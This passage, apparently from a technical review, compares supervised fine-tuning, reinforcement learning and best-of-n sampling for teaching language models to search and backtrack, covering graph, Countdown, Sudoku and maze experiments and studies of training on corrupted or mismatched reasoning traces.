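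In a graph with W=3, K=10 and L=5, the fine-tuned model picks a branch at random and goes straight to its leaf. If this is the wrong leaf, the model has to turn round, because a leaf has only one edge. On the way back to the fork, it must cross ten stages and ten links. When it is about to cross a stage, five of the six available edges lead towards the fork, but when it is about to take a link, only one of the six does. Any wrong move turns it outward, and it then goes all the way back to the leaf, as it was trained to do. The chance of reaching the fork in one attempt is (5/6 × 1/6)¹⁰, or about one in 370 million.

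Wei and Kim give the expected time to reach the target as of order W·Lᴷ after SFT and W·K after RLVR. In the example, these are 3×5¹⁰, or about 29 million, and 3×10 = 30, up to constant factors. The proof shows only that the SFT time is at least of this order. The recurrence behind it grows by a factor of (L+1)²/L per stage, which is 7.2 in the example, not 5, and gives about 1.6 billion steps to leave each wrong branch. The RLVR figure leaves out a factor of about four. In a simulation with W=K=15, the trained model took 900 steps, or 4WK, which would be 120 steps in the example.

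In this model, SFT on perfect solutions makes the search several hundred thousand times slower. The table before fine-tuning describes a random walk, and the standard formula for such walks gives an average of about 4,000 steps to the target. The random walk also often turns the wrong way, but it soon turns again instead of going all the way to the leaf.

An outside program can prevent most of the damage by keeping the model from crossing the same edge twice in the same direction. Wei and Kim show that the expected time after SFT then falls to order W·K·L, which is 150 in the example. The program keeps the record of crossed edges that the model lacks, much as it would in external search, but the model still wastes proposals on edges that the program rejects.

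### How the model learns to retreat

In RLVR, the model walks through the graph by itself, and its score is 1 for reaching the target minus a penalty for each step. The proof lets every attempt run until it succeeds, so all attempts earn the 1 and differ only in length. The length penalty therefore provides the entire training signal. Without it, an attempt that wandered for a million steps would score the same as one that went straight to the target. (A limit on the length of attempts could play the same part.)

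The model often enters wrong branches, so its attempts contain the states that shortest paths leave out. At each of these states, training makes moves with fewer expected steps remaining more likely. After a wrong leaf, another outward move leads back to the same leaf, while a move towards the fork brings the next branch closer. The move towards the fork becomes more likely because it shortens the attempt, and nobody has to label it as backtracking.

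Wei and Kim show that early training can make retreat less likely at middle depths. A model heading back in the middle of a branch may have come from the wrong leaf, but it may also have turned round by accident on the way to the right one, in which case it should turn outward again. As the outward moves become reliable, these accidental turns disappear. Heading back then indicates that the leaf was wrong, even though the model has no memory of the leaf it visited. From then on, training strengthens both the outward moves and the retreats.

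### The same loss with different examples

Wei and Kim then return to supervised learning, training a fresh copy of the pretrained table with the next-step loss on the RLVR model's traces, dead ends included. In these traces, d(s) is above zero for the states on the way back, and in every example the next move from those states leads towards the fork. The same formula that left these entries unchanged under SFT on shortest paths therefore moves them in the right direction. The resulting model reaches the target in time of order W·K, as the RLVR model does.

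The obstacle is therefore the content of the examples rather than supervised learning itself. A partial version of the experiment also supports this. In simulations with six branches of six stages, Wei and Kim supplied correct moves for a random fraction of the states on the way back, and the search became faster as that fraction grew.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that do take the target into account. It assumes that the model's prediction depends only on the current node and the target. Under that assumption, the best solution under SFT reproduces the frequencies in the data. If 70 per cent of the examples at node A with a given target go to node B next, the model also goes to B 70 per cent of the time. If a combination of current node and target never occurs in the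 data, any prediction for it fits the data equally well.

They also prove that basic reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, has the same loss as SFT on the model's own correct attempts. Its advantage comes from the new paths the model finds as it explores. With this reward, the model learns nothing from failed attempts, so it can learn to backtrack only from successful attempts that contain a dead end. The self-training in Stream of Search could use such attempts because its model already wrote searches.

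### When useful examples are missing

Wei and Kim's second model learns from a teacher that has mastered the same graph. More often, the available text consists of textbook proofs and worked solutions that leave out the failed attempts. *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) argues that imitation fails on such text for two reasons.

One reason is that the model drifts away from its training examples when it works alone. In one constructed task, the first step in a chain of calculations is very hard to learn, but each later step follows easily from the one before. During training the model always sees the correct first value, so it predicts the final answer almost perfectly. When it works alone, it gets the first value wrong about half the time, and the error spoils every later step. The final answer depends on only four of the inputs, so the model could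 learn to calculate it directly, but during training the easier rule of working from the previous step fits just as well.

A graph with two rows of nodes illustrates the other reason, the lack of search. The model may start in either row, and some edges let it change rows. It has to find a path that uses only zero-weight edges, and only the upper row leads to the exit. After the first node, it only needs to take the zero-weight edge each time. But the right first node depends on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs have a particular value, and learning such a rule by gradient descent takes exponentially many steps. The model therefore chooses the wrong row about half the time.

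If ten of these graphs follow one another, the model solves all ten about once in 1,024 attempts. As in the path-star task, the first choice is hard to make but easy to check, because reaching the end of the lower row shows that it was wrong. A model that could turn back would therefore need at most two tries per graph, or 20 in all.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also doubt that reinforcement learning would discover this retreat. Common methods draw a batch of attempts and reinforce those that score above the batch average. If the chance of success is far below one divided by the batch size, every attempt usually fails, so all scores are equal and the model learns nothing. Wei and Kim's attempts have no time limit and start from a random walk that already turns back by chance, which explains why their result seems to contradict this one. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from a model trained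 on finished solutions, which never include the end of the lower row.

RLVR's starting point would also matter in Wei and Kim's graph. If RLVR began with the table that SFT produces, any practical length limit would cut off nearly every attempt that entered a wrong branch. The successful attempts would be those that chose the right branch immediately, leaving RLVR no examples of turning back to reinforce. Reinforcement learning experiments would need to test how far this applies to large language models.

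Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a teacher's search traces may not help either, because the student makes different mistakes from the teacher. They propose the Diligent Learner, which is trained entirely by supervised learning. As in Beresnev and colleagues' method, training works backward from the end of known solutions and turns the model's own failed steps into examples of backtracking.

The method guarantees a minimum success rate if each new step is correct with probability at least γ and the model almost always returns to the right place. The model gets B = ⌈log(T/δ)/γ⌉ attempts at each step, where T is the limit on the length of a chain and δ sets the acceptable risk of failure. With γ=0.2, T=10 and δ=0.01, B is 35, and the model succeeds at least 96 per cent of the time with no more than 306 retreats. If each step is correct with probability exactly 0.2, a model that can't turn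 back gets eight steps in a row right about once in 390,000 tries.

These conditions are demanding. In this example, the model must not fail to return to the right place more than about once in 10,000 times, although Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say the method can tolerate more errors in which the model doesn't go back far enough. The guarantee also requires γ to stay high throughout the chain. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on logic-circuit problems that get harder with each step. In small models, γ fell faster and faster as the chains grew longer, but it fell less in the strongest models.

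### From the table to a language model

Wei and Kim's theorems describe a table with a separate entry for each state, so learning to move outward has no effect on the moves back. A neural network uses the same weights for both, and a language model's pretraining data also includes many texts in which someone abandons an approach and tries another. Fine-tuning on finished solutions could weaken the tendency to turn back that the model learned from those texts or leave it mostly intact, and we can't determine which from the theorems.

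The RLVR experiments were somewhat broader. With RLVR, a one-layer transformer that started with the table's behaviour reached about 4WK steps, or slightly fewer. RLVR also worked when the branches had different lengths and numbers of edges. But these experiments all use one family of graphs, and they don't test whether SFT causes the same damage in a transformer.

The size of the gap also depends on how the model turns back. In Wei and Kim's graph, the model has to go back one edge at a time, which takes 20 correct moves in a row in the worked example. In a written search on a Countdown puzzle, it can return to the start with a single line that names the earlier state. The model still has to learn to write that line, but if it occasionally does, it won't need millions of attempts to leave a branch.

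Finally, the model generates its path without using the target, so it never has to detect a dead end. A leaf forces it to turn round, and a checker stops it at the right leaf. In Countdown, the model itself has to detect that 54 misses the target of 48, and a good solver would give up on 9×5 before trying all 48 ways to finish from there. Wei and Kim explain how a model could learn to go back once it has turned round, but deciding when to turn round is a separate skill.

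## One long written search against many short attempts at equal computing cost

The search trace shown earlier for the numbers 2, 5, 9 and 11 reaches four wrong totals before it reaches 48, yet counts as a single attempt. A model that writes finished solutions gets one total per attempt, so it would need five attempts to test as many totals. Stream of Search reports a gap of 51 per cent against 26 without correcting for this imbalance.

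A fairer comparison gives the finished-solution model as many attempts as it can make with the computation used for one search. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1−(1−p)ⁿ, a model with p=0.26 would reach 45 per cent in two attempts and 59 per cent in three. The three-attempt figure is higher than the search-trained model's.

That estimate is too high because p differs between puzzles. Ten attempts solve 65 per cent of puzzles if p is 0.1 on all of them, but only 45 per cent if p is 0.2 on half of them and zero on the rest. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the failure rate on any one problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, while a few very hard problems make the average over a benchmark improve much more slowly. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes an 8-billion-parameter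 Llama model that solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27 per cent of the time on average. Applying the formula to that average gives 96 per cent solved within ten attempts, but the rates measured on individual problems give 61 per cent. Researchers therefore have to sample the attempts to find out what best-of-n achieves.

### What a long text costs

Even with the same total number of tokens, one long text costs more than many short ones. Qin and colleagues measure cost in floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that a network performs. For N texts of T tokens each, written by a model with L layers, they use

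N × L × [c×T + d×T(T+1)/2]

Here c is the fixed computation per token in one layer, and d is the width of the layer. The second term grows with the square of the length because attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. In their 17-million-parameter model, c is about 2.2 million and d is 512. A search of 4,096 tokens takes about 43 per cent more computation than 16 texts of 256 tokens, and the same computation would produce almost 23 of the short texts.

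The formula somewhat underestimates the computation needed for long texts because it counts the operations attention uses to compare tokens but not the equal number it uses to combine them. Including these would add about a third to the computation for the 4,096-token search. Counting operations also ignores the time hardware spends moving data in and out of memory. *Kinetics* (2025) takes this into account for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and finds that attention, rather than the number of parameters, dominates the use of computing resources when models write a lot at inference.

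### Countdown and Sudoku

Qin and colleagues trained small models from random weights on two games. For Countdown, a depth-first solver guided by the sum heuristic attempted 500,000 four-number puzzles and solved 57 per cent of them. They trained the written-search model on the solver's traces. For the finished-solution model, they used only the 285,000 solved puzzles and cut each trace down to the successful path, keeping the format. Its training data therefore included no solutions missing from the other model's data, and contained far less text.

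In Sudoku, the player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. The boards were hard, with only about 20 cells filled at the start. The solver used seven human techniques for ruling out digits, guessed when these ran out, and went back when a guess led to a contradiction. It solved 98 per cent of the boards, and both models trained on 2.8 million of them. The Sudoku models had 38 million parameters and the Countdown models 17 million.

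Each test used 200 new problems. For each problem, the written-search model wrote one text of up to 4,096 tokens, and the researchers recorded how many problems it had solved at different lengths. The finished-solution model made n separate attempts at each problem, which counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

On Countdown, the finished-solution model did better at every compute budget. The written-search model solved 51 per cent of the 200 puzzles at its full length, while the finished-solution model solved roughly 70 per cent with similar compute. With 200 puzzles, each rate has a standard error of about three and a half points, so a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. On Sudoku, the written-search model did better at every budget.

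The finished-solution model gained about the same number of points each time its compute budget doubled, while the written-search model gained less with each doubling. Qin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the increasing compute that attention requires and to the model losing track of the states it has visited. The way the solver searches may also contribute. Many of its failed searches are short because it prunes the branch that contains the solution and then has nothing left to explore. A model that copies this will stop with much of its budget unused.

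### The need for a checker

The finished-solution model's lead on Countdown depends on a program that picks out the correct attempt. When Qin and colleagues instead used a majority vote, which takes the solution the model writes most often, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt. A single attempt succeeded less than 42.5 per cent of the time, the rate the model reached after reinforcement learning. Without a checker, the written-search model would have done better on Countdown too. Voting suits Countdown badly, though, because several correct solutions can split the vote. A written search compares each total with the target as it goes, so it needs no outside program to choose among its results.

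A perfect checker for Countdown takes almost no compute, but many tasks have only an imperfect one, such as software tests that miss some bugs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that wrong answers which pass the check limit the accuracy of repeated sampling, however many attempts are made. Iyengar derives the limit for a system that submits one of the accepted answers at random. Suppose p is 0.1 and the checker accepts every correct answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 0.1/(0.1+0.045), or 69 per cent, of the accepted answers are correct, and more attempts can't raise the success rate above that. On MATH, majority voting among the Llama model's attempts stays near 43 per cent, although at least one attempt is eventually correct on 98 per cent of the problems. Written search doesn't avoid this difficulty, because the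 model has to recognise a correct answer itself.

### Copied strategy and needless writing

Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the result on Countdown. One is that the written-search model copied the solver's strategy, including its inefficiencies. To test this, they counted mistakes, defined as wrong final totals before the correct one for the solver and the written-search model, and as failed attempts for the finished-solution model. The written-search model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the solver. The finished-solution model solved most puzzles in fewer than ten attempts, including many on which the solver made far more mistakes.

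They also compared which puzzles each model and the solver could solve within a given number of mistakes. They measured overlap as the number of puzzles both solved divided by the number either solved. The overlap with the solver was high for the written-search model and low for the finished-solution model. This is good evidence that the written-search model inherited the solver's order of exploration, but weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the finished-solution model had a better search strategy. That model may only have learned which opening steps often appear in solutions, and its attempts don't build on one another.

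If the solver's strategy is the problem, better traces should help. Qin and colleagues trained another model on traces from a mixture of 32 depth-first and breadth-first strategies. It outperformed the original written-search model and came close to the solvers' success rate, but it did not outperform the finished-solution model.

The other reason they give is that a model made to write every step may never learn to do any of the work in its activations. They therefore trained a model on depth-first traces that left out the last written step of look-ahead, so that it had to judge from the remaining numbers whether a branch would succeed. This model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the finished-solution model with equal compute.

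| | Shortened traces: solved | Shortened traces: failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces: solved | 83 | 19 |
| Full traces: failed | 41 | 57 |

Qin and colleagues describe the puzzles solved by the new model as a superset of those the original solved, but the original solved 19 that the new model did not. The new model solved 41 that the original did not, and a split of 41 to 19 would be unlikely if the two were equally good. The cause of the gain is less certain. The model evidently handled the omitted step without writing it, but shorter traces also fit more of the search within 4,096 tokens and take less compute to generate. Other researchers have shortened traces much further.

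Making the models larger widened the gap on Countdown. Across four sizes from 3 to 144 million parameters, the finished-solution model improved steadily while the written-search model did not improve. The original 17-million-parameter model already scored close to its solver's 57 per cent, so a larger model could only copy the same traces more exactly. On Sudoku, where the models scored far below the solver's 98 per cent, both kinds of model improved with size. Written search stayed ahead, though by less at larger computing budgets.

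### Why Sudoku favours written search

Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to the depth of the search tree. A four-number Countdown solution has three steps, while a hard Sudoku board has 50 to 60 empty cells. Many of these cells can be deduced from the rules once others are filled, but one wrong guess still makes the attempt fail, and the next attempt starts from the beginning.

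The games also differ in the quality of their solvers, which might explain the result equally well. To test depth more directly, the researchers made a deeper version of Countdown with eight numbers, in which the player must use the first four to make the fifth, then use the last four to reach the target. The finished-solution model's lead shrank greatly and at some budgets disappeared. A better solver is unlikely to be the reason, because a solver that succeeds on 57 per cent of single puzzles would solve only about a third of these two-part puzzles if the parts were independent.

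The deeper game also adds a checkpoint. If a model solves each half with probability 0.3, it gets both right in the same attempt 9 per cent of the time, so it needs about 11 full attempts on average, or 22 halves. A model that can solve the first half before starting the second needs only about seven halves. A written search can do this because the trace shows when the model has made the fifth number. A program that checked the first half separately would give the finished-solution model the same advantage, so the checkpoint may explain the result as much as depth does.

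In the opposite test, Qin and colleagues made Sudoku puzzles shallower by filling in ten more cells. Written search's lead shrank at every budget for the 38-million-parameter models, as they expected, but the results for the 17-million-parameter models were unclear.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, found a much larger advantage for written search on a task in which guessing is hard. Two of the authors also worked on the Countdown and Sudoku experiments. Each graph in the task is a chain of junctions, with a short and a long path between neighbouring junctions and a dead end at each one. The model sees two such graphs as a shuffled list of edges and has to find which of two end nodes connects to the start. The researchers trained small transformers from random weights on shortest paths, on the final path of a depth-first search, or on the whole search, with the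 same number of training tokens for each.

With five junctions, the model trained on whole searches always wrote a valid route. The one trained on the search's final path did so 11 per cent of the time, and the one trained on shortest paths never did. The shortest-path model could not predict the correct exit, so it chose at random among three exits at the first junction and four at each later one, which gave it a 1/(3×4⁴), or one in 768, chance of following the shortest route. A full search of the same graph visits at most about 50 nodes. In these experiments, one long search beat many short attempts at every total token count.

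They also tested three pretrained reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on a smaller version of the task, combining attempts by majority vote. With fewer than about a thousand tokens per attempt, the models did little better than chance and extra attempts hardly helped. When attempts were long enough for a search, accuracy was high and extra attempts raised it further.

Depth therefore matters most when the model cannot guess the next step. In Countdown, the model can partly judge from the sizes of the numbers which opening step will work, and it has to get only three steps right. In the graph task, the node labels are random, so they don't help the model choose a path at any junction.

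### After reinforcement learning

Qin and colleagues then trained both Countdown models further on the puzzles the models had already seen. They used GRPO, a form of RLVR that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem.

The written-search model improved at every token budget. At 4,096 tokens it solved nearly 70 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 57 per cent for the solver it had learned from. The puzzles it could solve within a given number of mistakes also overlapped less with the solver's than before. The improvement brought it level with the finished-solution model before reinforcement learning, without the checker that best-of-n requires.

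The finished-solution model gained most when it had only one attempt, solving 42.5 per cent of the puzzles. (The researchers also give the count as 82 of 200, which is 41 per cent.) Before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve all of these puzzles within 64 attempts, so the training had made existing successes more reliable. The attempts also became much more alike, and drawing more of them no longer helped much. At large budgets, the model did worse than it had before the training.

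The written-search model's gain may come from choosing better steps, from searching on after the solver would have stopped, or from both. Searching longer would help most at the largest budget, so the model's improvement at small budgets suggests that it also learned to choose better steps.

*Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated these two effects in another Countdown experiment, using a 228-million-parameter model that also started from random weights. The model can hand branches of its search to child texts, which run at the same time and return only a successful path. GRPO raised its accuracy from 75.5 to 83.4 per cent. But when the model was made to use ten child texts, its accuracy was 83.2 per cent before GRPO and 83.3 per cent after, so almost all the gain had come from searching more. For an ordinary written search, GRPO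 added only 2.7 points, much less than in the experiment by Qin and colleagues, and neither group's results explain the difference.

Dividing the search this way combines some advantages of both approaches. At about 20,000 tokens in total, the model solved 80.1 per cent of puzzles before reinforcement learning, while a majority vote among seven ordinary written searches solved 66.6 per cent. Even with a perfect checker, eight ordinary searches solved only 68.4 per cent, so they must often have failed on the same puzzles. Below about 4,000 tokens, the drawbacks of the child texts outweighed their benefits. Part of their advantage at higher token counts may come from the training data, because a solver that divides its trace among several texts can record a much larger search.

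Training on finished paths does not always prevent a model from learning to search later. Mirtaheri and colleagues took the model trained on the final paths of depth-first searches, had it attempt graphs with three junctions, and fine-tuned it on its own valid routes. Four rounds of this raised its success rate from 21 to 92 per cent, and its texts grew longer. Some of its early successes had already included backtracking, which the training could reinforce. By contrast, the Countdown model trained on finished solutions had learned a format with no line for returning to an earlier state.

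### When a failed attempt helps the next one

A written search keeps failed attempts in the text, where the model can learn from them, whereas best-of-n discards this information. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) works out when the information reduces the number of attempts. In its theory, a solution has n steps with at most W options at each. After a failed attempt, the model marks one step as wrong, and each mark multiplies that step's relative probability by e^(−η). The model can resume from any point it has not rejected.

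The result depends on which step the model marks. If it finds the earliest wrong step with probability at least q, the number of attempts it needs is of order

nWm + (nW/(qη))×log(1/γ) + (1/q²)×log(1/δ)

up to logarithmic factors. Here m is how often a mistake has to recur before the model can identify it, γ is the lowest probability that the untrained search gives to a correct next step, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The number of attempts grows roughly in proportion to n, while independent attempts need a number that grows exponentially with n.

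Suppose a problem has 20 steps, each with two options and an even chance of choosing correctly. Independent attempts succeed about once in a million. With q=0.5, η=1 and m=1, the constants in the proof give about 3,000 attempts in one written search for a 99 per cent chance of success. This is a count of attempts rather than operations, and the model has to attend to a longer text on each new attempt. But the extra computation grows only as a power of the text's length, so for deep problems it can't cancel the exponential saving in attempts.

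The saving comes from ruling out many continuations at once. On the Countdown puzzle, marking 45+9=54 as wrong removes one ending, while marking 9×5 as wrong removes all 48 endings that follow from it. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model marks only steps in the second half of a solution, its chance of choosing the right first step can stay unchanged through 2^(n/2) failures. If the model finds mistakes a few steps late, each step of delay multiplies the bound by roughly W. Marking a wrong step as promising can also reduce the chance of success by making that step more likely.

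This fits the results on Countdown. A depth-first solver abandons a bad first step only after trying the steps below it, so its traces are examples of finding mistakes late. The search tree also has only three levels, so even an exponential saving would be small.

It is less clear how well real models meet the conditions. Wolf and colleagues simulated their rule on artificial trees with three options per step and found the predicted difference, but the simulation assumed both the marking and the change in probabilities. They also inserted one error into chains of arithmetic and asked a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to find it. The model often picked the right step, though sometimes a later one. On competition mathematics, models often looped back to steps they had rejected, which the rule forbids. When distilled DeepSeek-R1 models always chose the most likely token, 83 per cent of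 failed texts from the 1.5-billion-parameter model contained such a loop, compared with 44 per cent from the 14-billion-parameter model.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, compared independent attempts with attempts that followed earlier answers, using Qwen3, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 models. For the same number of solutions, independent attempts did better on both competition mathematics and programming. Applying the same voting or selection to both kinds of attempt did not close the gap. Input length did not explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code left Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on programming problems at about 62–63 per cent.

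The main cause seems to be that models explored less after seeing an earlier answer. They wrote much shorter chains of thought, and their new solutions resembled the old ones more closely. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the same program three times in eight attempts, although it kept getting the same error message. Because the later attempts were shorter, the comparison did not use equal amounts of computation. It also covers only what happens between complete answers. Each attempt could contain its own written search, so we can't conclude from this result whether backtracking within an attempt helps.

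## Training on traces that are wrong or belong to another problem

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) paired each training maze with the trace of a search through a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched traces solved about as many mazes as models trained on the correct ones, and sometimes far more. If search traces help because they teach a model how to search, the mismatched traces should have been no use.

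### Mazes with a checkable search

Each maze is a 30×30 grid of open cells and walls, and the model has to write a route from a start to a goal. To make the traces, a program solved each maze with A* search and printed a line for every operation. The line "create 5 7 c3 c9" means the search has found the cell at position (5, 7), three steps from the start and an estimated nine from the goal. The estimate counts the rows and columns between the cell and the goal and ignores walls. The search keeps the cells it has found on an open list. It prints a "close" line each time it takes a cell off the list to look at its neighbours, and it stops when it closes the goal.

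Because the format is strict, a program can replay a model's trace line by line. The program keeps its own open list and list of closed cells. It rejects a whole trace, even one with hundreds of lines, if a single line is malformed, refers to a wall, creates a cell that isn't next to the one just closed, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace if the search never reaches the goal or leads to a different route from the model's answer. A route counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

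The models used a Qwen architecture with about 380 million parameters and started from random weights. Some trained on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two open cells. Others trained on 500,000 grids with randomly placed walls, generated as for Searchformer. The tests used 1,000 mazes of each of five kinds: the two training kinds, Kruskal mazes (many short dead ends), depth-first mazes (long corridors), and caves with open chambers and loops.

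### Results with swapped traces

For the swapped data, Valmeekam and colleagues kept every maze with its correct route and shuffled the traces among the mazes. Each trace was still a faultless A* search, but of the wrong maze. These are the percentages of correct routes:

| Training mazes and text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solutions only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
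| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they still gave the correct route afterward. Their traces typically either passed through a wall or began by closing a cell that was not on the open list, because the search they were writing started somewhere else.

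On Wilson mazes, the gap between 79.9 and 83.3 per cent is barely larger than chance would explain with 1,000 test mazes. The difference between these two models and the one trained only on solutions is large and unlikely to be due to chance. On mazes with random walls, the model trained on swapped traces did much better than the one trained on correct traces, and this held up when the researchers repeated the training with different starting weights and with a different shuffle of the traces. But they report no solutions-only model for random walls, so we can't tell how much of the 89.1 per cent came from having traces at all.

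Training on correct traces may give worse results there because correct traces are harder to write. A model that has learned to search by writing out a trace must keep hundreds of lines consistent, and one mistake can make the rest wrong. Malformed lines were the first error in 31 per cent of responses from the model trained on correct random-wall traces, compared with 4 per cent for the model trained on swapped ones. The swapped model can also make mistakes in its trace, but they matter little if its route doesn't depend on the trace.

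Mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. In a smaller experiment with 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7 per cent with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8 per cent with half and 60.0 per cent with three quarters. It then rose, and with all the traces swapped it matched or exceeded the result for correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from this U-shaped curve that consistency matters more than meaning. A plausible explanation is that the model has to learn two tasks from a mixed dataset, with fewer examples of each. It can copy the route from a trace that fits the maze, but otherwise has to work out the route from the maze.

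### Longer searches and reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on correct traces could handle longer searches than it had seen. They trained it on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* traces ran from 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Its accuracy was 67.8 per cent on new mazes in that range and 16.2 per cent on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Combining these rates with the share of valid traces gives the following breakdown, in per cent of all test mazes:

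| Length of the A* trace | Correct route, valid trace | Correct route, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 68 | 5 |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 60 | 8 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 22 | 13 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 8 | 8 |

Almost the entire decline comes from routes with valid traces. The researchers say that the model has picked up the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. That is possible, but every maze in the last two rows also requires a longer text than any in training, and a model may lose its place in a long text while still following a sound procedure. They did not run this test on a swapped model, so we don't know whether training on irrelevant traces would have led to a smaller or larger decline.

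Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 10,000 new mazes improved the routes but did not reliably improve the traces. On Wilson mazes, accuracy rose from 79.9 to 89.6 per cent for the model trained on correct traces and from 83.3 to 99.5 per cent for the model trained on swapped traces. On depth-first mazes, the swapped-trace model rose from 52.6 to 81.9 per cent, while the correct-trace model gained only eight points.

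The model trained on correct random-wall traces changed most strikingly. On its own kind of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of correct routes that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. As a share of all test mazes, correct routes with valid traces fell from 46 to 39 per cent, and correct routes with invalid traces rose from 11 to 50 per cent. Training had apparently rewarded something other than a faithful A* search, though it might still have been a search. Much of the increase in errors came from lines that closed a cell the trace had never created, which would also happen if the model simply skipped some "create" lines to save space.

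### A pretrained model gives a different picture

In an appendix, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A* operations written out in English. They describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but the comparison with solutions only comes out quite differently (correct routes, in per cent):

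| Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Solutions only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Training on swapped traces greatly improved the model, but so did training on finished solutions without traces. Adding swapped traces to the solutions brought no clear benefit on any kind of maze, and on caves it lowered the score by 23 points. Adding correct traces raised the score by 21 points on depth-first mazes, where there was room for improvement, and every correct route there came with a valid trace. The content of the trace therefore mattered for this model. The researchers suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included maze problems, so that it needed to learn only the answer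 format. This would explain why solutions alone were enough on the easier mazes.

### Wrong content and wrong order

Long chains of thought in ordinary language have no checker, but researchers can damage them in controlled ways. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, took 4,618 correct traces that a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had written for mathematics problems. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on different damaged versions and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

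| Training traces | Average score (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70 per cent of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

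Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters much more than the content of its steps. Small differences in the table mean little, because one benchmark has only 30 problems and another has only 40. For example, removing a fifth of the words like "wait" gave a lower average than removing half of them. But damaging the structure lowered scores by ten points or more, which is too large a drop to dismiss.

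The result for digits is weaker evidence than it seems. When 70 per cent of the digits are random, the original digit still appears 37 per cent of the time, because some random replacements happen to be correct, while each wrong digit appears only 7 per cent of the time. A model trained to predict the next token can therefore still learn that the correct digit is most likely. When all the digits are random, every digit is equally likely, and the score falls to 2.7 per cent. So the model probably tolerated errors in its training text because it could still learn the correct digits, and we can't infer that it solves problems when its own text contains wrong numbers. The conference version, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), drops the subtitle that structure, not content, is what matters, and its abstract says more cautiously that training on incorrect content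 still brings significant gains.

Swapping whole traces and shuffling the steps within them damage the training data in different ways. A swapped A* trace is coherent but doesn't match its maze. A model can learn to write such traces fluently and learn separately to find the route. A shuffled trace is about the right problem, but its steps don't follow from one another. Li and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of responses from a model trained on shuffled steps opened with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The model also referred to cases it had never introduced.

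Replacing every step with steps from other problems breaks both connections and gave the worst result apart from fully random digits. Li and colleagues did not train on a whole coherent trace from another problem, so their experiment doesn't contradict the maze results. They also left the worked explanation at the end of each example intact, and their model could already solve more than half of the problems before training.

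### How an irrelevant trace could help

The swapped maze models must get their routes from the maze description, because their traces contain nothing else about the maze. In that sense they find the solution internally, though not necessarily by search. They might recognise the right turn at each junction as they write the route. It is also unclear why a model with an irrelevant trace solves 83 per cent of Wilson mazes while a model without one solves 10 per cent.

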